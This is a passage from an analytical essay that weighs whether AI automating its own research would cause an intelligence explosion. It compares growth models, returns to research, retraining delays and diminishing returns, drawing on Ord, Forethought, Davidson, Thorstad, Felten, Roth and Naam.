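Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short. Some improvements take decades, such as developing a successor to the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. A better method for a model's initial training takes months. An AI system can take only seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools. But a loop that improves only the scaffold leaves the model unchanged, and Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly.

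The slowest processes involve physical construction. Thorstad argues that mining, building factories and equipment, and generating power are unlikely to all become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, but the project also had to build huge plants to produce uranium and plutonium for its bombs.

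Improving software doesn't require new factories, but it still requires training runs. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from a research group, reports that training a leading model took about three months as of March 2025. If every improvement required a new model and nothing made training quicker, each round of design would take at least that long. However, developers can use an efficiency gain to shorten training instead of making a smarter model. If training becomes twice as efficient, they can train an equally capable model with half as much computation and, if the work can be spread over enough chips at once, in half the time.

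Forethought estimates that, without retraining, the efficiency of AI software might have to double about five times before the pace of research doubles. With retraining, efficiency would have to double six times, because one doubling would go into halving the training time. Progress would still accelerate, but more slowly. In a more aggressive scenario, retraining raises the requirement from one doubling to two.

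Retraining causes a longer delay if AI takes over the research suddenly, before developers have shortened their training runs. In one of Forethought's simulations, software efficiency goes to infinity in about five months if every improvement takes effect at once, and in about 16 months if developers must retrain models and the first run takes 100 days. If the first run takes 30 days, retraining roughly doubles the wait. Some improvements, such as better prompts, better tool use and more efficient ways of running a finished model, need no retraining and could shorten the wait.

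These results count against the claim that retraining would prevent acceleration, but they do not resolve Ord's objection, because Forethought's models contain no minimum training time. Training time can keep halving forever in the simpler calculation, and retraining is continuous in the simulation. If training runs cannot get shorter than some fixed time, acceleration from this source ends when they reach it. A minimum of one day would allow runs to become about 90 times shorter than they were in early 2025, while a minimum of one month would allow only a factor of three. The length of the minimum therefore matters more than whether one exists, and nobody has measured it. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading developers to report their current generation times.

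### What Ord expects once rounds stop shortening

When generation time reaches its minimum, equal gains produce a straight line and proportional gains produce an exponential. Ord finds the exponential quite plausible, and describes an explosion with four phases:

1. Human researchers drive exponential growth at something like the familiar pace.
2. AI does more and more of the work, which brings generation times down towards machine speed. The percentage growth rate keeps rising, so growth is super-exponential.
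3. Generation times stop falling. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Capability approaches some upper limit, and growth slows and flattens out.

Suppose the first round takes a year, and each round raises capability by 10 percent and takes 10 percent less time than the one before. With no minimum round length, infinitely many rounds finish by year 10 and capability becomes infinite. If no round can take less than a month, an observer would see the same progress for the first nine years, but the rounds stop shortening after 9.2 years, when capability is about ten times its starting level. By year 10 it is 23 times the starting level and is slightly more than tripling every year.

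The approach to the minimum is likely to be less abrupt than in this example. Ord notes that growth rates would rise more slowly towards the end of the second phase, so any neat super-exponential curve would fit only the earlier part. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he thought that recursive self-improvement would probably not set off an intelligence explosion, though he did not rule it out.

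### Where a straight line could still matter

The constant tenfold speed-up that already worries Ord could happen if automation cut the length of a design round from a year to about five weeks and no further. If each round brought the same gain, a hundred rounds that would have taken a century would then take a decade. Growth would accelerate only while the rounds were getting shorter, and would be linear before and after that period.

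Machines could also overtake people through linear growth, without any speed-up. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, defines this "linear takeover" broadly as one form of growth outpacing another, so it could happen even if people were improving too. If people kept gaining three points a decade, machines would still overtake them as long as the machines gained faster.

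If machines gain one point a year from zero, and human intelligence runs from 100 to 105, they spend a century below the human range and five years passing through it. Sandberg quotes the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who said of whether computers will ever be as smart as humans, "Yes, but only briefly." Sandberg adds that people notice differences near their own level much more readily than differences far below it, so machines' apparent intelligence might grow like e^(a+bt) while their actual intelligence grows like a + bt. On that assumption, machines in year 90 would seem about 22,000 times less intelligent than in year 100, although they would already have covered nine tenths of the distance to the human range.

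This model does not require AI to do AI research. Human engineers working at a constant pace could produce all of the linear growth, so a linear takeover is not an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. It could start one, though, because machines that pass through the human range of ability also become able to do the engineers' work.

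## The view that software can drive an explosion without any growth in computing power

Better software gets more out of existing chips, so it avoids the slow work of building chip factories. Eth and Davidson think that if AI took over AI research, progress could well keep accelerating even if the stock of chips stopped growing. They call this a software intelligence explosion.

Proponents of this view use "software" to mean everything except the hardware, including the structure of a neural network, the training method and data, and the prompts and tools that people add to a finished model. They assume a fixed stock of chips to isolate one feedback loop, but they expect the stock to keep growing, which would make an explosion more likely. The question matters for policy because many proposals for governing AI rely on tracking chips. If software improved quickly enough, the number of chips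 would be a poor guide to what the leading developers could do.

### More researchers on the same chips

Training a leading model takes much more computation than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained a model can afterwards run many copies. Eth and Davidson put the number at hundreds of thousands in early 2025 and expected many millions within a few years. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, make a similar estimate for OpenAI. Its chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and models working on research tasks for up to eight hours produced about 500,000 tokens each. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower.

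That estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

A large new workforce would speed up research when it first arrived. Whether progress then kept accelerating would depend on two opposing effects. Better software lets the same chips run more researchers, but each improvement also uses up some of the easier discoveries. Eth and Davidson illustrate the balance with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so that the same chips can run two researchers.

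Suppose each doubling also doubles the number of researchers but takes three times as many papers as the last. The first three doublings need 2, 6 and 18 papers and take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and infinitely many fit into eight months. The border is a factor of two, as it was for the hardware doublings. At that factor, the papers needed grow as fast as the number of researchers, so every doubling takes two months and growth is exponential.

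### The standard model

Most recent work on the question starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 as a model of technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ scales the rate of progress. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ is 0.6. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time efficiency doubles, the percentage growth rate that a given number of researchers can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β, so it halves if β is 1.

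With a fixed human staff, efficiency eventually rises as t^(1/β). This growth is linear if β is 1, and slower than exponential for any β above zero. To keep efficiency growing exponentially, the staff must grow too. If research labour grows at a rate n, efficiency eventually grows at the rate λn/β.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. Because it links the growth of software to the growth of research effort, researchers can estimate it from past human work, before AI takes over the research. If effort has grown exponentially, as it roughly has in AI, r equals the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort.

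Now let AI do all the research. With computing power C, the amount of AI labour is proportional to C × A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. In suitable units, L = CA, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, this becomes the basic growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, with a growth exponent p of 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular if λ > β, or equivalently if r > 1. Here r is the returns to research, whereas *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r for the growth exponent p. The two quantities both equal 1 when λ = β but usually differ otherwise. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, returns to research are 1.2 and the growth exponent is 1.1.

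Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) generalise the condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask by what percentage dA/dt rises when A rises by 1 percent and all outside inputs, such as chips and human labour, stay fixed. Progress accelerates if the answer is above 1. In the standard model, the answer is 1 − β + λ, where 1 − β is the direct effect of past discoveries and λ is the effect of the extra AI labour. Progress could therefore slow down even if AI did all the research, contrary to Good's assumption that machines able to design better machines would unquestionably bring an explosion. The sum can also change as software improves, so acceleration may start and later stop. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is still too weak to sustain acceleration by itself, though it is getting stronger.

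The standard model assumes that every doubling of cumulative effort brings the same number of software doublings. Eth and Davidson expect this partly because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, and because each idea improves software by some percentage instead of a fixed amount. Similarly, in many industries, costs fall by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles, a pattern that has held for decades in transistors and solar panels. But that evidence comes from production rather than research, and Eth and Davidson say this assumption is one of the likelier sources of an error that would overturn their analysis.

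### Fixed, linear and exponential computing power

The model directly implies how much growth in computing power an explosion needs. The table shows how A grows in the long run when AI does all the research.

| Returns to research | Fixed computing power | Linear growth in computing power | Exponential growth in computing power, at rate g |
|---|---|---|---|
| r below 1 | A rises as t^(1/(β−λ)) | A rises as t^((1+λ)/(β−λ)) | Exponential, at rate λg/(β−λ) |
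| r equal to 1 | Exponential | Super-exponential, but never infinite | Double exponential, but never infinite |
| r above 1 | Singular | Singular | Singular |

These results come from moving all the terms in A to one side of the equation, which gives A^(β−λ−1) dA = δC^λ dt. If β is greater than λ, integrating shows that the increase in A^(β−λ) is proportional to the running total of C^λ. That total grows like t if computing power is fixed, like t^(1+λ) if it grows linearly and like e^(λgt) if it grows exponentially. Raising each to the power 1/(β−λ) gives the first row.

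If β equals λ, the logarithm of A rises linearly with the same running total, which gives the second row. If β is less than λ, the exponent β − λ is negative, so A^(β−λ) falls linearly as the total rises. A becomes infinite when A^(β−λ) reaches zero.

An explosion therefore needs no growth in computing power if r is above 1. If r is below 1, even exponential growth in computing power produces only exponential growth in software. If r is exactly 1, adding the same number of chips each year is enough to make software growth super-exponential.

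Progress would be exponential if r were exactly 1, which seems very unlikely. But Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep progress close to exponential by tightening controls when it seemed too fast and relaxing them when it seemed too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted COVID restrictions.

In the table, computing power grows independently of AI progress. If AI also designed better chips or earned money to buy more, C would depend on A, and the combined loop could be explosive even with r below 1.

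For example, if λ = 0.6 and β = 1, then r is 0.6. Efficiency rises as t^2.5 with fixed computing power and as t^4 with linear growth in computing power. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, efficiency grows about fourfold a year (2.5^1.5 = 3.95). That is faster than the threefold yearly gain Genewein and colleagues estimate for current algorithms, but the growth rate stays constant.

### Why r above 1 need not mean fast

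Changing β to 0.5 raises r to 1.2, which makes efficiency grow to infinity in a finite time. The next table compares three values of β with a fixed stock of chips. In each case λ is 0.6, and efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of threefold a year.

| Year | β = 1 (r = 0.6) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 9 | 12 |
| 5 | 18 | 243 | 2,900 |
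| 9 | 55 | 20,000 | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

In the last column, efficiency becomes infinite after 9.1 years. For the first year, it is hard to tell apart from exponential growth.

An explosion in this case does not require growth in computing power, but growth would shorten the wait from most of a decade to a few years. If computing power grew linearly, each year adding as much as the original stock, efficiency would become infinite after 4.6 years. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, this would take 3.3 years.

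If computing power is fixed, the time until software efficiency becomes infinite in the model is 1/((λ − β) × g₀), where g₀ is the initial growth rate. This time depends on the difference between λ and β, whereas r is their ratio. Chan and colleagues use average estimates from three areas of AI research, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months. Each later doubling then takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. The pace of progress is ten times higher after about 17 months, and efficiency becomes infinite in the model about two months later.

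Their value of r, about 1.4, is only slightly higher than the 1.2 in the nine-year example. The explosion comes much sooner because the gap between λ and β is about four times as large and the initial growth is faster. But a λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than twice as fast. This is hard to reconcile with the usual interpretation of λ as a penalty for duplicated effort, which would keep it at or below 1.

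Progress can also be fast for a while if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which AI takes over the research, the first doubling of software takes a month, and r is 0.7. Leaving duplicated effort aside, each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the last. The first five take about 300 days and improve software about 30-fold, which they think is roughly comparable to a year of recent AI progress from software and hardware together. If r is 3 instead, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three months.

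### How far software could improve

Returns to research (r) cannot stay above 1 forever, because a fixed stock of chips can do only so much, however good the software. At that limit, r must fall to zero. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect the limit to lie just above the first AI systems that can replace human researchers. Humans were probably just the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent possible. The first such AI systems will also probably need far more computation to train than a human brain performs while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

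Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, try to estimate how far software efficiency can improve before it reaches its limit. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10²⁸ operations and that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ while learning over 30 years. Matching human learning would therefore make training 10,000 times more efficient. They expect considerable room beyond that, partly because people don't live long enough to take in as much data as their brains could use. Allowing for uncertainty at each step, they put the limit between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first automated researchers, and admit that the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

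In their model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. They also include the sudden speed-up when AI first takes over the research, supposing that 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times faster than a person, replace each human researcher. Research labour rises 900-fold, but their median estimate is that software progress becomes only eight times faster. From many simulations with different assumptions, they estimate a probability of about 60 percent that more than three years of AI progress at recent rates would happen within one year, and about 20 percent that more than ten years would.

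In these forecasts, the sudden speed-up matters more than the later acceleration. The median starting value of r is 1.2, so r falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings available. With every parameter at its median, the pace of progress rises by only about a sixth after the initial eightfold jump and then starts to fall. The growing AI workforce still matters, because without it progress would slow much sooner. But three years of progress in one year would require little or no sustained acceleration, so Davidson and Houlden's 60 percent is not the probability of a lasting super-exponential trend.

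### What the model leaves out

The standard model tracks the number of AI researchers but not their intelligence. Ord also points out that even unlimited effective compute might leave AI weak in fields with no clear way to score its output.

Eth and Davidson try to account for smarter systems by counting software as doubled when an improvement raises total cognitive output as much as doubling the number of copies would. This definition is consistent, but it requires a way to convert improvements in quality into an equivalent number of copies. Chan and colleagues do this by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. They also note that existing estimates of r measure training efficiency, whereas the number of copies depends on how efficiently a finished model runs.

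Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to converting quality into quantity at all. If enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible and instead models research as a set of tasks that must all be done. In the model, AI can do some of the tasks, people must do the rest, and the numbers of people and chips are fixed.

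In this model, improving efficiency alone eventually fails to sustain an explosion because the tasks humans still do limit overall progress. Raising only the share of tasks that AI can do also fails, because the same AI workforce must cover more tasks. An explosion requires both to improve quickly enough. Each has its own version of r, and both must be above 1, so faster progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other.

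How much the human tasks hold back research depends on how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, and Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61. At that value, if people must still do half of the tasks, unlimited AI labour can raise research output to at most six times what the people would produce alone. If they must do a tenth of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times.

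The standard model has no such ceiling because it assumes that AI can do everything. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every task, but progress can still accelerate forever if the share left to people shrinks fast enough. A software explosion occurs in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments, which the basic equation omits. When Davidson and Houlden include it, a given increase in AI labour speeds up research much less under their median assumptions.

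Chan and colleagues also caution that economists have tested such models mainly on growth of a few percent a year. The models may not hold for a research workforce that grows many times faster, especially since researchers have to solve some problems in sequence.

### Whether retraining would stop the loop

The equation also assumes that every discovery improves the AI workforce immediately, but some discoveries help only after developers have trained a new model. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that this delay could slow an explosion but doubt it would prevent one.

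They cite improvements that need no retraining, such as better prompts, as well as fine-tuning, which trains a finished model a little further. AI researchers might also find ways to alter parts of an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

Developers could also divide each efficiency gain between shorter runs and better models. In Eth and Davidson's example, a training run takes two months and better algorithms make training 30 times more efficient. Developers use a factor of three to shorten the run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model.

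Developers choose the length of training runs partly on economic grounds. They weigh the benefit of finishing sooner against the cost of chips and the prospect of cheaper ones later. If progress were so fast that a model became outdated within weeks, they would have a strong reason to shorten their runs.

Davidson and Houlden test the effect of shorter training runs in a version of their model where training time must halve each time the pace of software progress doubles. This changes the probabilities of fitting three or ten years of progress into one year by at most two percentage points. The small effect is not very surprising, because their median case has little acceleration for retraining to slow down.

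Retraining matters more in scenarios that would otherwise be very fast. In Forethought's simulations, if the first training run takes 100 days, software efficiency takes more than ten months to reach infinity unless the assumptions are very extreme. Retraining lengthens one of the faster scenarios from 1.3 months to 4.6.

A minimum length for training runs would rule out infinite growth but would not by itself end the acceleration. If r stayed above 1, each new model would still bring a larger percentage gain than the last, even if every training run took the same time.

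## The view that even exponential growth falls short

Thorstad objects that all of these models need very fast growth that continues while intelligence multiplies many times over. By Thorstad's definition, the intelligence explosion hypothesis consists of three claims: the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow, its growth will accelerate, and the acceleration will last until machines far more intelligent than people control humanity's future. The last claim requires a great deal of growth. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, AI researchers who defend the hypothesis, say that an intelligence explosion must reach at least a hundred to a thousand times the human level.

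### Speed and shape

This definition excludes linear growth, which does not accelerate. Exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms, and Thorstad thinks it is often too slow. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law, the same increase would take 20 years.

Those examples show that slow exponential growth is not an explosion. They do not show that exponential growth is too slow in general, because the result depends heavily on the rate:

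| Growth | Time to reach 1,000 times the start |
|---|---|
| Linear, adding the starting level every year | 999 years |
| 2 percent a year | 349 years |
| Doubling every two years | 20 years |
| Doubling every year | 10 years |
| Hyperbolic, starting at 10 percent a year | 10 years |
| Tenfold every year | 3 years |

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute already grows tenfold a year. If capability grew in proportion, it would rise a thousandfold in three years with no change in the growth rate. The hyperbolic curve in the table takes more than three times as long to reach the thousandfold mark, although it reaches infinity soon afterwards. Over any period that people might plan for, the speed of growth can therefore matter more than whether it is exponential or hyperbolic.

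Automation could also make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* estimates how much faster AI software would improve if AI took over the research but the feedback loop was too weak to sustain acceleration. Computing power grows at a constant exponential rate in this calculation, but progress still speeds up, partly because the number and quality of AI researchers grow faster than those of human researchers did.

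In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (Noahpinion, 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith points out that in about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that no human mathematician had been able to solve. Nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. Smith doubts that people living through one could easily distinguish it from the rapid progress they already see.

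Thorstad would presumably reply that a high growth rate has to last. At tenfold a year, a thousandfold increase takes only three years, but it takes ten doublings at any speed. If each doubling is harder than the one before, faster growth means that researchers meet the same difficulties sooner. Thorstad is also arguing against a narrower claim than the word "explosion" may suggest, and sets aside weaker claims about AI and economic growth as contentious but worth serious consideration.

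### The burden of proof

Thorstad calls sustained growth of this kind an extraordinary claim, meaning one that is improbable before anyone considers the specific evidence for it, and only strong evidence can make it credible. Suppose the claim's initial probability is 1 percent. Evidence that is ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false raises the probability to about 9 percent. Raising it to 50 percent takes evidence that is 99 times more likely. It is therefore not enough to show that an explosion is physically possible or that a few considerations favour it.

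Thorstad also gives reasons to expect growth to slow. One is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first and later catches take hours or days instead of minutes. For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. One cause of the decline is the growing stock of knowledge that researchers must master. Thorstad grants that AI would be better than people at mastering it, but this would not replace the easy ideas that have already been found.

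Bottlenecks are another reason that even exponential growth may fall short. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth cannot be sped up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Physical limits and high costs also restrict some routes to improvement. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it, though this claim depends on how one measures intelligence.

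Past acceleration does not remove the burden of proof, because acceleration can end. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. Economic models describe its growth as exponential or even hyperbolic for much of the twentieth century, but forecasters now expect it to peak at less than three times the 1975 level.

The population example is a good reason not to extend a curve without understanding what drives it, and the same caution applies to predictions that a curve is about to flatten. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects cases in which forecasters expected a trend to level off too soon. Official forecasts wrongly predicted, year after year, that the growth of solar power would level off. The United Nations has repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to stabilise. In early 2026, Wharton researchers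 forecast slower growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, but the next model released was above their curve. The essay recommends studying the process behind a trend, as epidemiologists do when they estimate how many people a disease can still infect.

### What economic history suggests

How low the initial probability should be depends partly on how unusual super-exponential growth is. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* (2018), a post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human society grows this way.

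The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment on the post. Output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but he pointed out that almost every measure of human output grew faster than exponentially over longer periods. Population growth, for example, rose from about 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1. Christiano agreed that growth rates cannot keep rising forever. He thought the open question was whether technology allows them to reach 10 or even 100 percent a year, which most people would call a singularity.

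Tom Davidson examined the long-run record of economic growth in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. World output grew by well under 0.1 percent a year for most of the past ten thousand years, and by about 3 percent a year in recent decades. One explanation for the acceleration is a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, and better techniques fed more people. The loop broke when richer societies began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can build more AI workers.

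*Additive Growth* (2022), by the economist Thomas Philippon, studies total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Economists usually assume that it grows by some percentage each year. Philippon compared this exponential model with a linear one, in which productivity grows by the same amount each year, using US data since the Second World War and data for 23 countries going back to 1890. In one test, he fitted both models to the earlier years and compared their forecasts with what happened later. The linear model did better, and the exponential forecast was too high. Over several centuries, the yearly gain increased a few times and stayed roughly constant after each increase.

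If productivity starts at 100 and gains two points a year, it grows by 2 percent in the first year but only 1 percent after fifty years. Such growth is a poor model for an explosion. But Philippon's findings do not contradict the long-run record, since occasional jumps in the yearly gain can add up to acceleration over centuries. They also do not test Davidson's loop, because in the countries and decades Philippon studied, higher productivity did not produce more researchers the way better AI software would. Growth has accelerated before, which makes accelerating growth less extraordinary than Thorstad and Felten suggest, but it did so over millennia rather than within a few years.

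### Whether the loop is even exponential

In a second post for CITP, Felten argued that exponential growth does not imply an explosion either. A savings account that pays 1 percent interest grows exponentially, but its owner never experiences a "wealth explosion". Much faster exponential growth may also have gradual effects. Computing power grew about 60 percent a year for roughly fifty years, a ten-billion-fold increase. Felten thought this had been important but had not fundamentally changed human existence. People do not value calculation for its own sake, and each further doubling of computing power does less for the things they do value, such as health.

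Chess programs improved almost linearly on the standard scale of playing strength for over thirty years, while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. Felten suspected that designing intelligent machines has similarly diminishing returns. If a machine's ability to design other machines rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence I, then dI/dt is proportional to log I. Intelligence at time T is then roughly proportional to T log T, which grows only slightly faster than a straight line.

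Suppose intelligence starts at 10 on some scale and initially grows 23 percent a year. If design ability keeps pace with intelligence, a thousandfold increase takes 30 years. Under Felten's logarithmic assumption it takes about 1,240 years, and if intelligence rose by the same amount each year it would take about 4,300.

Felten's conclusion depends on both the logarithm and a second assumption, that a given amount of design ability adds a fixed amount of intelligence per year. If it added a fixed percentage instead, the equation would be dI/dt = I log I, Ord's example of doubly exponential growth. Felten found strongly diminishing returns very plausible because of complexity theory, the study of how much more computers can do as resources grow, but acknowledged that nobody knows whether machine design resembles chess.

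The computer scientist Aaron Roth built a toy model to find out what the loop needs to achieve even exponential growth. The model has a stock of completed research, R, and a level of intelligence, I. Research accumulates at a rate equal to the system's intelligence, so dR/dt = I. The crucial assumption is how strongly intelligence depends on the research completed so far. In the table, I = R^a, both quantities start at 1, and one unit of time is how long it would take to double the original stock of research at the starting pace.

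| Link between intelligence and research | Growth of intelligence | Time to reach 1,000 times the start |
|---|---|---|
| I = R^1.1 | Infinite at time 10 | 4.7 |
| I = R | Exponential | 6.9 |
| I = R^(2/3) | Quadratic | 92 |
| I = R^(1/2) | Linear | 1,998 |
| I = R^(1/3) | Slower than linear | 1.5 million |

Growth is exponential only if doubling the stock of research always doubles intelligence. If intelligence rises as research raised to a power below 1, growth eventually becomes slower than exponential, even though the system's research keeps getting faster. If intelligence rises only with the logarithm of research, it is still below 17 at time 1,000,000. Roth concluded that the usual story of an intelligence explosion requires AI design to be one of the rare tasks without diminishing returns, which he thought unlikely.

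In the basic growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, the exponent p equals 2 − 1/a. This loop therefore produces linear growth when researchers must quadruple their total work to double a system's intelligence.

Readers of Roth's model objected that proportional returns are not an extreme case. If discoveries multiply one another, as Moravec first assumed, intelligence rises exponentially with the number of discoveries and the feedback loop produces a singularity. Roth conceded that multiplying gains make strong feedback more plausible. The model also omits computers. If a more intelligent system could build or buy more of them, it could do more research without relying on better ideas alone.

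### Diminishing returns and hyperbolic growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu develop the point about extra machines in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic arguments. In today's economy, output can pay for more factories but cannot quickly produce more people. If AI could replace human workers, output could pay for more labour too. Doubling both machines and AI workers would then roughly double output even without new ideas, and any ideas the larger workforce found would raise output further. Growth could therefore be hyperbolic even if each idea was harder to find than the last. Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth plausible on these grounds but warn against high confidence in it.

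Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth, including Davidson's, already allow for declining research productivity. But this does not remove Thorstad's worry, which is about how far the growth must go. AI may still move somewhat beyond present knowledge as new ideas become harder to find. Over many rounds of self-improvement, however, even a small rate of decline in research productivity compounds into a large total decline.

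That is true, but the research workforce also compounds. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, it doubles whenever software efficiency does. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the tenth takes 38 times as much work as the first. But 512 times as many researchers are available, so it takes about a thirteenth of the time. If each doubling takes 2.5 times as much work as the last, the tenth takes about 3,800 times as much work as the first and more than seven times as long. Thorstad's compounding argument holds only in the second case, and it doesn't establish which case describes AI. Settling the dispute requires measuring how quickly ideas get harder to find compared with how quickly the workforce grows.

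### Why a straight line is a weak basis for a rapid takeoff

Some people who expect AI to transform society soon still expect its progress to be roughly linear. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect. Lambert expects AI models to become central to developing their successors, but expects friction to weaken this feedback loop. As developers put more agents and computing power into a problem, a larger share of the work is lost or repeated.

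When growth is linear, the percentage growth rate falls every year. A system that adds an amount equal to its starting level each year grows 100 percent in the first year, 10 percent in the tenth and 1 percent in the hundredth. To reach a thousand times its starting level within three years, a system would have to add almost 28 times that level every month. By the last month, that gain would be an improvement of less than 3 percent.

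Past linear progress also depended on inputs that grew exponentially. This is clearest in Felten's chess example, and the steady productivity gains Philippon describes came in decades when research spending rose greatly. Suppose a capability score rises by one point with each tenfold increase in computing power. If computing power grows tenfold each year, the score rises by one point a year. If computing power instead grows each year by its original amount, the first point takes nine years, the second takes 90 and the third takes 900.

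Extending such a straight line into the future therefore assumes that the exponential inputs will continue. AI researchers might supply those inputs by making software more efficient or paying for more chips, but the forecast would still depend on exponential growth. Without exponential inputs, something else would have to keep the line straight, such as design rounds that get steadily shorter.

### Naam's estimate of the missing strength

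In a September 2026 essay, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects very rapid progress and thinks AI will eventually improve itself without human help. But he distinguishes autonomous self-improvement, which could still have diminishing returns, from a runaway loop, which would need accelerating returns. He doubts that developers will achieve a runaway loop without a major conceptual breakthrough.

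In a simple interpretation of the estimate, the loop works like a chain reaction and sustains itself if each improvement leads to another at least as large. If the loop is five to ten times too weak, each improvement leads to one a tenth to a fifth as large. An outside improvement of 100 units then produces another 10 to 20, those produce 1 to 4 more, and the total approaches 111 to 125. Self-improvement would add 11 to 25 percent to the progress from human researchers and new chips, and it would stop soon after that progress stopped.

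Read this way, Naam's estimate corresponds to returns to research (r) of 0.1 to 0.2, far below Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2. The two sides may partly disagree about what counts as an improvement. Davidson and Houlden count gains in how efficiently software uses its chips. Naam's October follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, separates speed from intelligence, which he defines as the ability to solve harder problems. More agents can finish many tasks sooner, but in the experiments he reviews, they do much less to help a system solve harder problems. A feedback loop could improve one of these measures much more than the other. Naam calls his estimate a "tentative calibration" that should change as new data arrive.

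The follow-up also shows that the input needed to double output depends heavily on the type of diminishing returns. If output grows as the square root of input, doubling output takes four times the input. With an exponent of 0.2, it takes 32 times the input, and with 0.1, it takes 1,024 times. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of the input adds only a fixed amount to output, and some results flatten even faster. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, assume that doubling the research workforce makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. Naam thinks the best evidence on large teams of agents points to logarithmic returns or worse. Returns that weak could not sustain a runaway loop if each doubling of software efficiency also took a fixed percentage more research than the last.

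Naam also cites a comparison from OpenAI in which a 124-fold difference in each researcher's token use went with only a 1.6-fold difference in the number of experiments. If this relationship held, doubling the tokens would yield only about 7 percent more experiments. But experiments also need computing power, so the figures may reflect a shortage of chips as much as weak returns to AI labour. They also leave out any improvement in the quality of the experiments.

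The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose argument Noahpinion quotes, expects the loop to strengthen abruptly. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from unreliable arithmetic to solving a famous open problem in about three years. In both fields, systems can practise thousands of times on problems whose answers a computer can check. Patel estimates that an automated researcher working ten times faster than a person, without nights or weekends off, would do about 50 times as much work each week.

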